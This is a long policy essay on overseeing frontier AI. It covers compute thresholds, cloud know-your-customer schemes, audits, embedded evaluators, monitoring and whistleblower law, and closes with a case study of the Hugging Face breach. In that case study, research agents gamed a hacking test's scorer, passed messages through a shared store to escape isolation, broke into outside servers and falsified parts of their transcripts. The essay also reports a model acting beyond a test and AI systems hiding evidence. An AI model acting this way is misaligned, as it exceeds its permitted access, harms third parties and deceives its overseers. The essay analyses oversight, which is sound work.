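The Commerce Department tried to turn parts of this policy into regulations. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September it proposed quarterly reports from developers and owners of computing clusters. It had finalised neither rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on his first day. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* contrasts Biden's order with Trump's voluntary, capability-based order of June 2026.

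Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to return to a compute threshold. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would make federal testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement would protect companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but Congress might take years to correct an outdated threshold. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had passed no federal AI law as of October 2026.

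Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model above the threshold, so its duties can start months before the model is finished. But the company doesn't have to tell the state that training has begun. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had to rely on outside analysts' estimates to say that only a few models exceeded the threshold.

The EU's version is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to risky models that the numerical criteria miss.

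### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Developers' own declarations will miss any developer that ignores its duty to report. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose getting the information from the companies that rent out the chips. Banks already have know-your-customer duties, which require them to check who their clients are and report suspicious activity.

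The scheme would begin with billing records. Providers charge by the hour for each type of chip, so they can convert a customer's bill into an upper estimate of the operations performed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer passed the threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's company registration, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the computing was for. The provider would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without completing these checks.

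The provider would keep these records and report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on US sanctions or export-control lists, companies with unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than the leading models need. Egan and Heim were partly concerned that companies in China could rent online the advanced American chips they could not legally import. A provider can switch off rented chips, but the government can't recall exported ones.

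A customer might try to evade the checks by splitting its orders among providers. If it divided a training run of 10^26 FLOP equally among five providers, each would see 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% of the threshold, and none would trigger a warning. Banks have the same problem with clients who break up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit because the chips need very fast connections to one another. Providers could compare customer lists to detect this, although Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing.

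Billing records would also produce false alarms. Egan and Heim estimate that development can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers repeat and refine their work. At the upper end, a company training a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would rent 1.6 × 10^26 in total. A company that only ran a popular chatbot, and trained nothing, could also exceed the threshold. Providers generally can't inspect a customer's work to tell whether it is training, and some sell services designed to make inspection technically impossible. They could check how the customer had asked them to connect the chips, which tends to differ between training and use, and then question the customer.

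Enforcement also matters. From 1972 to 1985, regulators weren't enforcing American banks' reporting duties, and the banks largely ignored them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

A more serious weakness is that some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres and so would be reporting on themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own chips might keep the same records, but officials would still lack an independent source. The scheme would therefore work best for monitoring newcomers or foreign customers who rent American chips, and less well for some of the companies most likely to build the most capable models.

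### The case for counting compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case on four properties of computing power. Large computing facilities are detectable. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can keep them from a particular buyer, which is nearly impossible with a published algorithm. Compute is quantifiable. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government can learn a lot from a few companies.

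Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to reduce without weakening the model. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, but using a tenth of the compute with the same methods would make the model itself worse. The argument is weaker near a threshold, because stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 would make almost no difference to the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the criticism that companies might stay just below SB 53's threshold.

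The greatest advantage of compute reporting is probably that it can inform governments before training begins. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them in detail and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff costs. A government that knew of a planned run could ask about security before there were any weights to steal and reserve testers for the months when the model would be ready.

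Compute records can also reveal a company that reports nothing. If a developer files no incident reports, officials can't tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them or hid them. A cloud provider's records exist whether or not anything goes wrong. If they showed that a company had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company hadn't told any authority about a model, officials would know to question it.

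### The case against

A compute figure doesn't indicate how a model behaves. Two developers could each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, one carefully and one carelessly, and report the same number. During a test, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the real State Department. Its training compute would have been the same if it had stayed within the test.

Compute also does not measure risk directly. Research on scaling laws has found that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these relationships is imperfect. Even if each is fairly strong, the overall relationship between compute and risk can be weak. For example, if the correlation at each step were 0.8 and the deviations were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk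 would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The true figures are unknown.

The best-known critic of fixed compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher. She argued in 2024 that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

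Efficiency gains are one reason it changes. Suppose developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. The newer model would be far below California's line and barely above the EU's. After another year it would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below both. Cheaper chips would bring it within reach of more developers. Using Heim and Koessler's price and their estimate that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, the cost would fall from $70 million to about $4 million in the first two years.

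Developers can also reduce the compute they need by building on existing models. In *distillation*, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a downloaded model took 10^26 FLOP to train, fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards might therefore take less than 10^24.

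Reports of training compute also leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If a model breaks into a certain system in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker with enough chips and no fear of being noticed can therefore make the model much more effective without changing its training compute.

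*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at the time of use could make thresholds based on training computation unworkable, since a model below a threshold might match one above it. This effect has limits. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation, because its performance would plateau until further research found ways to improve it. Counting computation at the time of use toward the threshold would also be awkward, because the result would depend on each user as well as on the model.

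Reporting all uses of compute might reduce this gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log everything their chips do and publish how the total is divided. In one of their illustrations, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute, and falls to 20% under a slowdown. Such figures would show a large shift towards internal use that no training report would reveal. But companies would classify their own work, and could describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

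### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits. They reply to Hooker that a threshold should select models for closer examination, which should then determine the safeguards each model needs. They compare this to US environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller risk assessment. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls thresholds an easy though imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Bommasani and colleagues agree that thresholds may work best as an initial filter, and advise against using them alone.

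This answer is a good one for harmless models above the compute threshold. Their developers have to do some paperwork and an evaluation, and in the EU they can ask for an exemption. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them closely enough to correct the mistake.

Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for later improvements. They cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They did not expect enhancements to let a model skip several generations, but they wrote in 2024, before developers began to rely so heavily on computation while a model is in use.

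A lower threshold would cover more models, and the number covered is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators may not have the staff to examine them all.

Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to monitor the most advanced models of the day, they should raise it as the leading companies use more compute. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they should lower it as that ability takes less compute to produce. Advances in other models don't make the weapon less dangerous, although better defences might. A fixed threshold won't serve either purpose for long, because it will come to cover models that are no longer near the frontier and miss efficient ones with abilities that once seemed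 alarming.

### What this means for incident reporting

When a compute threshold determines which developers must report incidents, the law can miss serious incidents caused by models trained with less compute. For example, a company might train an agent by distillation, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the agent might escape its control and disable a hospital's computers. If the company has never trained a model with more compute, California's law does not require it to report the event, even if patients die. Officials could learn of it from the hospital or the press, but they might never receive the developer's records.

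A large company's smaller models can also fall outside the rules. California's categories for stolen weights, loss of control and deception refer to frontier models, so a company above the threshold need not report every such event involving a model below it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. No public register shows whether its training passed 10^26 FLOP.

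Companies mostly decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy to show the danger that companies may simply conclude the rules don't apply to them. An authority could compare a register of large training runs with the incident reports it received, and ask companies that had never filed a report why they hadn't. The register would be useful for this even to a regulator who thought compute a poor measure of risk.

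Heim and Koessler include incident reporting among the oversight duties that a compute threshold can reasonably trigger. They also argue that cruder measures should be paired with cheaper duties, and that stricter duties justify higher thresholds. By that reasoning, the threshold for reporting incidents could be much lower than the one for compulsory evaluations, because a company has to test every covered model but files an incident report only when something has gone wrong. Watching for incidents still costs money, so a very small developer might need a simpler version of the duty.

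### Triggers other than compute

California leaves open some questions about who its law should cover, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts this among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Lawmakers have several alternatives to compute:

| Trigger | Example | When a company knows it is covered | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
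| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP in California | Before training | Distilled and efficient models; heavy computation during use |
| Training cost | $100 million in SB 1047 | Before training | The same models, and larger ones as chips get cheaper |
| Company revenue | $500 million a year for California's "large" developers | After the financial year | New companies with capable models and few sales |
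| Research spending | $1 billion a year in Anthropic's proposed framework | During or after the year | Companies that develop capable models cheaply |
| Capability | Hacking skill under Executive Order 14409 | After testing | Dangers outside the test, and models that nobody submits |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users, one of the EU's criteria | After release | Internal use, and copies that people run themselves |

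Revenue is easy to check from audited accounts, and a revenue threshold spares companies that can't afford lawyers, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before selling anything, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales might only be experimenting with a chatbot. Most of SB 53's requirements therefore apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and the compute thresholds. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a developer to stay below the revenue threshold by splitting into smaller firms.

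Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer of very large models if the company's yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product. A small company that had distilled a capable model would not be covered, as under California's law. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model.

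Capability is closest to what regulators want to know, but measuring it requires testing the model, which is difficult. It is also a bad basis for deciding who must tell the government that a model exists, because a developer might not learn that it was covered until the model was finished, and a company could avoid the duty by not testing.

A capability trigger has a further problem for incident reporting, because an incident is often the first evidence of a capability that nobody had tested for. A law could instead require a report whenever a specified event occurs, as the crash-reporting rule for cars does, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. The authority would not need to know in advance which models were dangerous, but it would have to tell thousands of companies that have never thought of themselves as frontier developers that the duty applies to them.

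## Audits, monitoring, whistleblowers and outside researchers

Incident reports, company tests and compute declarations mostly depend on what a developer chooses to reveal. To check them, an authority needs records that the developer can't easily edit, or information from someone else, such as an auditor, an employee or an outside researcher. Developers still control much of what these people see.

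### What an auditor examines

An audit compares a company's conduct with a written standard. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws.

Each company writes part of the standard it is audited against. It must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides on releases, protects model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. A vague framework will make the audit easier to pass.

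It is less clear whether the auditor must check the incident reports. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. But a clause about equivalent federal laws seems to imply that audits also cover incident reporting, and National Law Review describes the signed act's audit as covering compliance with the whole act. On the narrow reading, an auditor would confirm that a company had a procedure for identifying incidents but would not have to check whether it had reported them.

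The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, so officials may see less than the auditor did.

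An auditor can easily check that a promised test took place, but it is harder to check how well the test predicts a model's behaviour in use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. A company can also follow its framework and still release a model with a danger the framework doesn't cover.

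### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a December panel that he and his colleagues are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to deal with this conflict (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A state could pick the auditors itself and bill the companies, but it would need officials to run the system, and Fiefia said legislators wanted to avoid expanding government. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said at the same panel that lawmakers first have to define what an audit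 would measure.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry. A companion law, SB 813, deals with how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. The registry does not itself oblige developers to buy an audit.

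The legislature weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules. An early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later can still have a reason to please it.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company is to have an independent board committee that receives the auditor's findings. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that government officials also keep the ability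 to verify compliance, MeriTalk reports.

Donations can replace fees from developers. METR, the non-profit that has investigated several of the 2026 incidents, accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. Refusing payment from the companies removes the commercial motive, but METR still depends on them for access.

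### Estimating how many incidents went unreported

An auditor can check whether a developer's procedures exist. With access to the developer's logs, the auditor can also read a random sample and estimate how many incidents the company failed to report.

Suppose a developer has records of 1 million runs in which an agent could reach outside computers. The auditor reads 5,000 chosen at random and finds 10 reportable incidents, four of which the company had reported. Each run in the sample represents 200 in the full set, so the auditor would estimate 2,000 incidents, 1,200 of them unreported. The estimate of unreported incidents is based on only six cases, so its 95% range is wide, from about 440 to 2,600, but even 440 would show that the company's reporting had failed.

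This works badly for rare events, such as the six runs behind Anthropic's first three break-ins. The auditor can improve the odds by using a program to divide the records into suspicious and unsuspicious runs and then sampling both groups:

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Incidents found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for signs such as an unexpected internet connection | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | About 200 |
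| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 0 | Between 0 and about 300 |

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/10,000 × 998,000 ≈ 300 incidents for the second group. So the best estimate is about 200 incidents, but there could be about 500. An auditor who read only the flagged runs would not know about this uncertainty, which is larger than the estimate. Subtracting the incidents the company reported from the total gives the number it didn't report.

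The auditor can also compare two separate searches, a method ecologists use to count animals. Say the developer finds 40 incidents and the auditor, searching the same records independently, finds 30, of which 24 are also on the developer's list. The developer found 24 of the auditor's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are probably about 80% of the total:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

Together they found 46, which leaves about four that both missed. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If both use the same AI model to read transcripts, they will tend to overlook the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

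None of these methods can find incidents in records that the auditor never receives. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, ran into this problem when they visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps. An auditor should therefore compare the number of transcripts it receives with another count, such as the number of jobs in the data centre's records.

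The logs also contain far too much text for people to read. The Hugging Face investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). People would have to reread part of the sample to measure the agents' error. If the agents caught only half of the incidents that people found, the auditor would have to double the estimate. The logs need protection too, since METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

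A sampled estimate would also be useful in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An independent sample of OpenAI's logs could help a judge decide whether 80 is too high or too low.

### Evaluators inside the companies

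An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. Auditors check conduct against a standard, but an embedded evaluator can also pursue questions the standard doesn't cover, such as why a training run rewarded a certain behaviour. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Embedded evaluators rely on an agreement with the company they examine, whereas bank examiners have the backing of a regulator.

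Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it with "employee-like access". But as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI says it was not seeking approval rights over full reports, and Anthropic says the description does not fit all its discussions.

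Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the closest so far to what Amodei promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

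Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also directly pays some evaluators, including Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should be both an evaluator and a business partner.

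OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently |
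| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader look at monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

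The assessors see much less than an employee can. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts it. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi raises the more serious objection that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

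Apollo's publication terms are better than critics sometimes suggest. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers so, and they would at least know where information was missing.

Few results have appeared so far. METR reports that in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found vulnerabilities. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's latest risk report in October and November. Apollo will finish around March 2027 if it takes its full four months.

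Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face report and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### Monitoring models in use

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can log what users ask, what the model answers and which tools the model uses. A program scans the logs and passes suspicious cases to staff, who can review the whole account and ban the user. The account's history matters because a single question about growing bacteria is probably innocent, but a month of questions about growing, drying and dispersing them is not. A careful attacker can split those questions among several accounts or companies so that no single reviewer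 sees the pattern.

Most of a monitor's alarms will be false when misuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million daily conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous, and staff would have to read thousands of innocent people's private messages to find them.

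Privacy therefore limits monitoring, and better software can only partly fix this. A company can restrict who reads flagged conversations and delete logs after a few weeks, and a hospital or law firm may refuse to buy the service unless it does. But early deletion destroys evidence. A 30-day limit would have erased the transcripts of Anthropic's January break-in long before anyone found it. Privacy also restricts outside checks. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, so it will have trouble judging how well the company monitors its customers.

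Participants in a NIST workshop said that ordinary security tools, which monitor networks, devices and logins, can miss a prompt injection or an AI agent exceeding its permissions, ExecutiveGov reports. They called for records of the model's reasoning and execution as well. Investigators need these records because an agent may act differently when rerun under similar conditions. Model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each hold some of the records, so participants also wanted contracts to guarantee access to evidence after an incident.

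Such monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* adds that users can easily remove the safeguards, and that a developer can't take back a released model. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates, although its distributors withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Tests before release matter more for open-weight models, yet the documentation for DeepSeek's v3.2, a capable open-weight model from December 2025, mentioned no safety tests. Openness helps oversight in one way, by letting outside researchers study the model without anyone's permission.

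### Employees who know

If a company detects an incident and decides to hide it, its logs won't help anyone outside, but an employee can still report it. OpenAI's staff told Reuters about the hijacked German wiki site when the company had said nothing in public.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling state or federal authorities, or a responsible person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk or about a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois's act follows the same pattern. It requires the company to update the anonymous employee on its investigation every month and to share the disclosures every quarter with its directors, except any director the employee accuses.

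These protections are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. They also apply only if the danger is extreme or the company has broken the law. An employee who told the police about the false murder tip while Anthropic was still preparing its report would probably have had no protection under either act, because the tip posed no catastrophic risk and no state law required the company to report it.

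The Illinois text's list of protected recipients omits journalists and outside evaluators, which is already a practical problem. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would be a problem for embedded evaluators, who rely on employees to tell them where to look.

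A legislature could extend whistleblower protection to employees who report to accredited evaluators. Companies would object that employees might pass on trade secrets without permission, but evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so the added risk seems modest.

Whistleblowing also works only when somebody knows about the problem, so it can expose concealment but can't make up for poor detection. Apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the January break-in before August 2026, and even the best legal protection for whistleblowers would not have produced a report of it before then.

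### Outside researchers and public databases

Outsiders can test a released model without a contract. If they find a flaw, such as a jailbreak, they can report it privately and give the developer time to fix it before publishing it. Security researchers have worked this way for decades. In AI, a developer's terms of use may forbid this testing, and researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a legal safe harbour for third-party evaluators.

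*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) combines such protection with a standard form for flaw reports and a system for passing them to everyone affected. One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so if a researcher tells only one developer, the others remain exposed. But sharing the report more widely also gives more people the chance to leak it before all the companies have fixed the flaw.

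Outside researchers can find flaws before anyone exploits them, but without access to a company's logs they can't tell whether anyone already has. They also can't test a model that the company uses only internally. Transluce, working as an outsider, discovered signs of AI agents on government websites and could publish them. It is also one of OpenAI's assessors, which lets it examine unreleased models, but it can't tell the public what it finds about those that stay internal.

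Public databases collect events that are already known. Editors at the AI Incident Database, which supplied the 1,365 records for the study by Mumtaz and colleagues, review submissions that are usually based on news reports. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to gather news articles and group those about the same event, so it lists many more events. The two totals aren't comparable because the databases use different methods and definitions.

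Both depend heavily on the press, which can distort comparisons badly. Suppose a famous chatbot causes 20 incidents in a year and journalists cover half of them, while software that decides welfare payments causes 200 and journalists cover 2%. A database built from the news would contain 10 chatbot incidents and four welfare ones. Events in countries with few reporters, or reported only in languages the collectors don't search, will also be missing.

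The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, since one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. But they can include only what somebody has made public. For example, a news search could not have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police until Anthropic published its report.

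## Five cases set against each instrument

An oversight instrument can look strong or useless depending on the event considered. The five cases here differ in whether anyone intended harm, whether a large developer was behind the model, and whether there was a single event someone could have reported.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they fetched software packages from a shared internal store. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were exchanging messages through the store and using it to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

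The break-in happened during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task legitimately, they looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

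METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

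Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell from these events that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

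OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI prompted an investigation, which found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. On 20 July, the two companies shared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company's records alone had been enough to connect the two events. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

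OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. It missed or did not act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the store, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

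A duty to report near misses might have brought in an outsider at this stage. Counting from the alarm of 27 June, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But the responders of 27 June saw nothing they thought serious enough to stop, so they might not have filed a report. An official who received one would also have had to judge the incident more serious than they did.

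Monitoring had the best chance of catching the breach. OpenAI uses programs that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it learned from the investigation. Alarms also help only if staff act on them, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

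An auditor could have found the gap by asking which activities OpenAI monitored, without predicting anything about agents. The company was monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so a list of monitored activities would have made the missing tests obvious. Reading the logs would have been harder. METR found that agents trying to fool the scorer had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

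A test before release would probably have looked reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Testers who examined only the version meant for the public would therefore have been much less likely to see the behaviour that caused the breach. An authority could have learned from a compute register that OpenAI had an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That would have been a good reason to ask questions, but it would not have revealed the message board.

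### California's threshold and the notice to the EU

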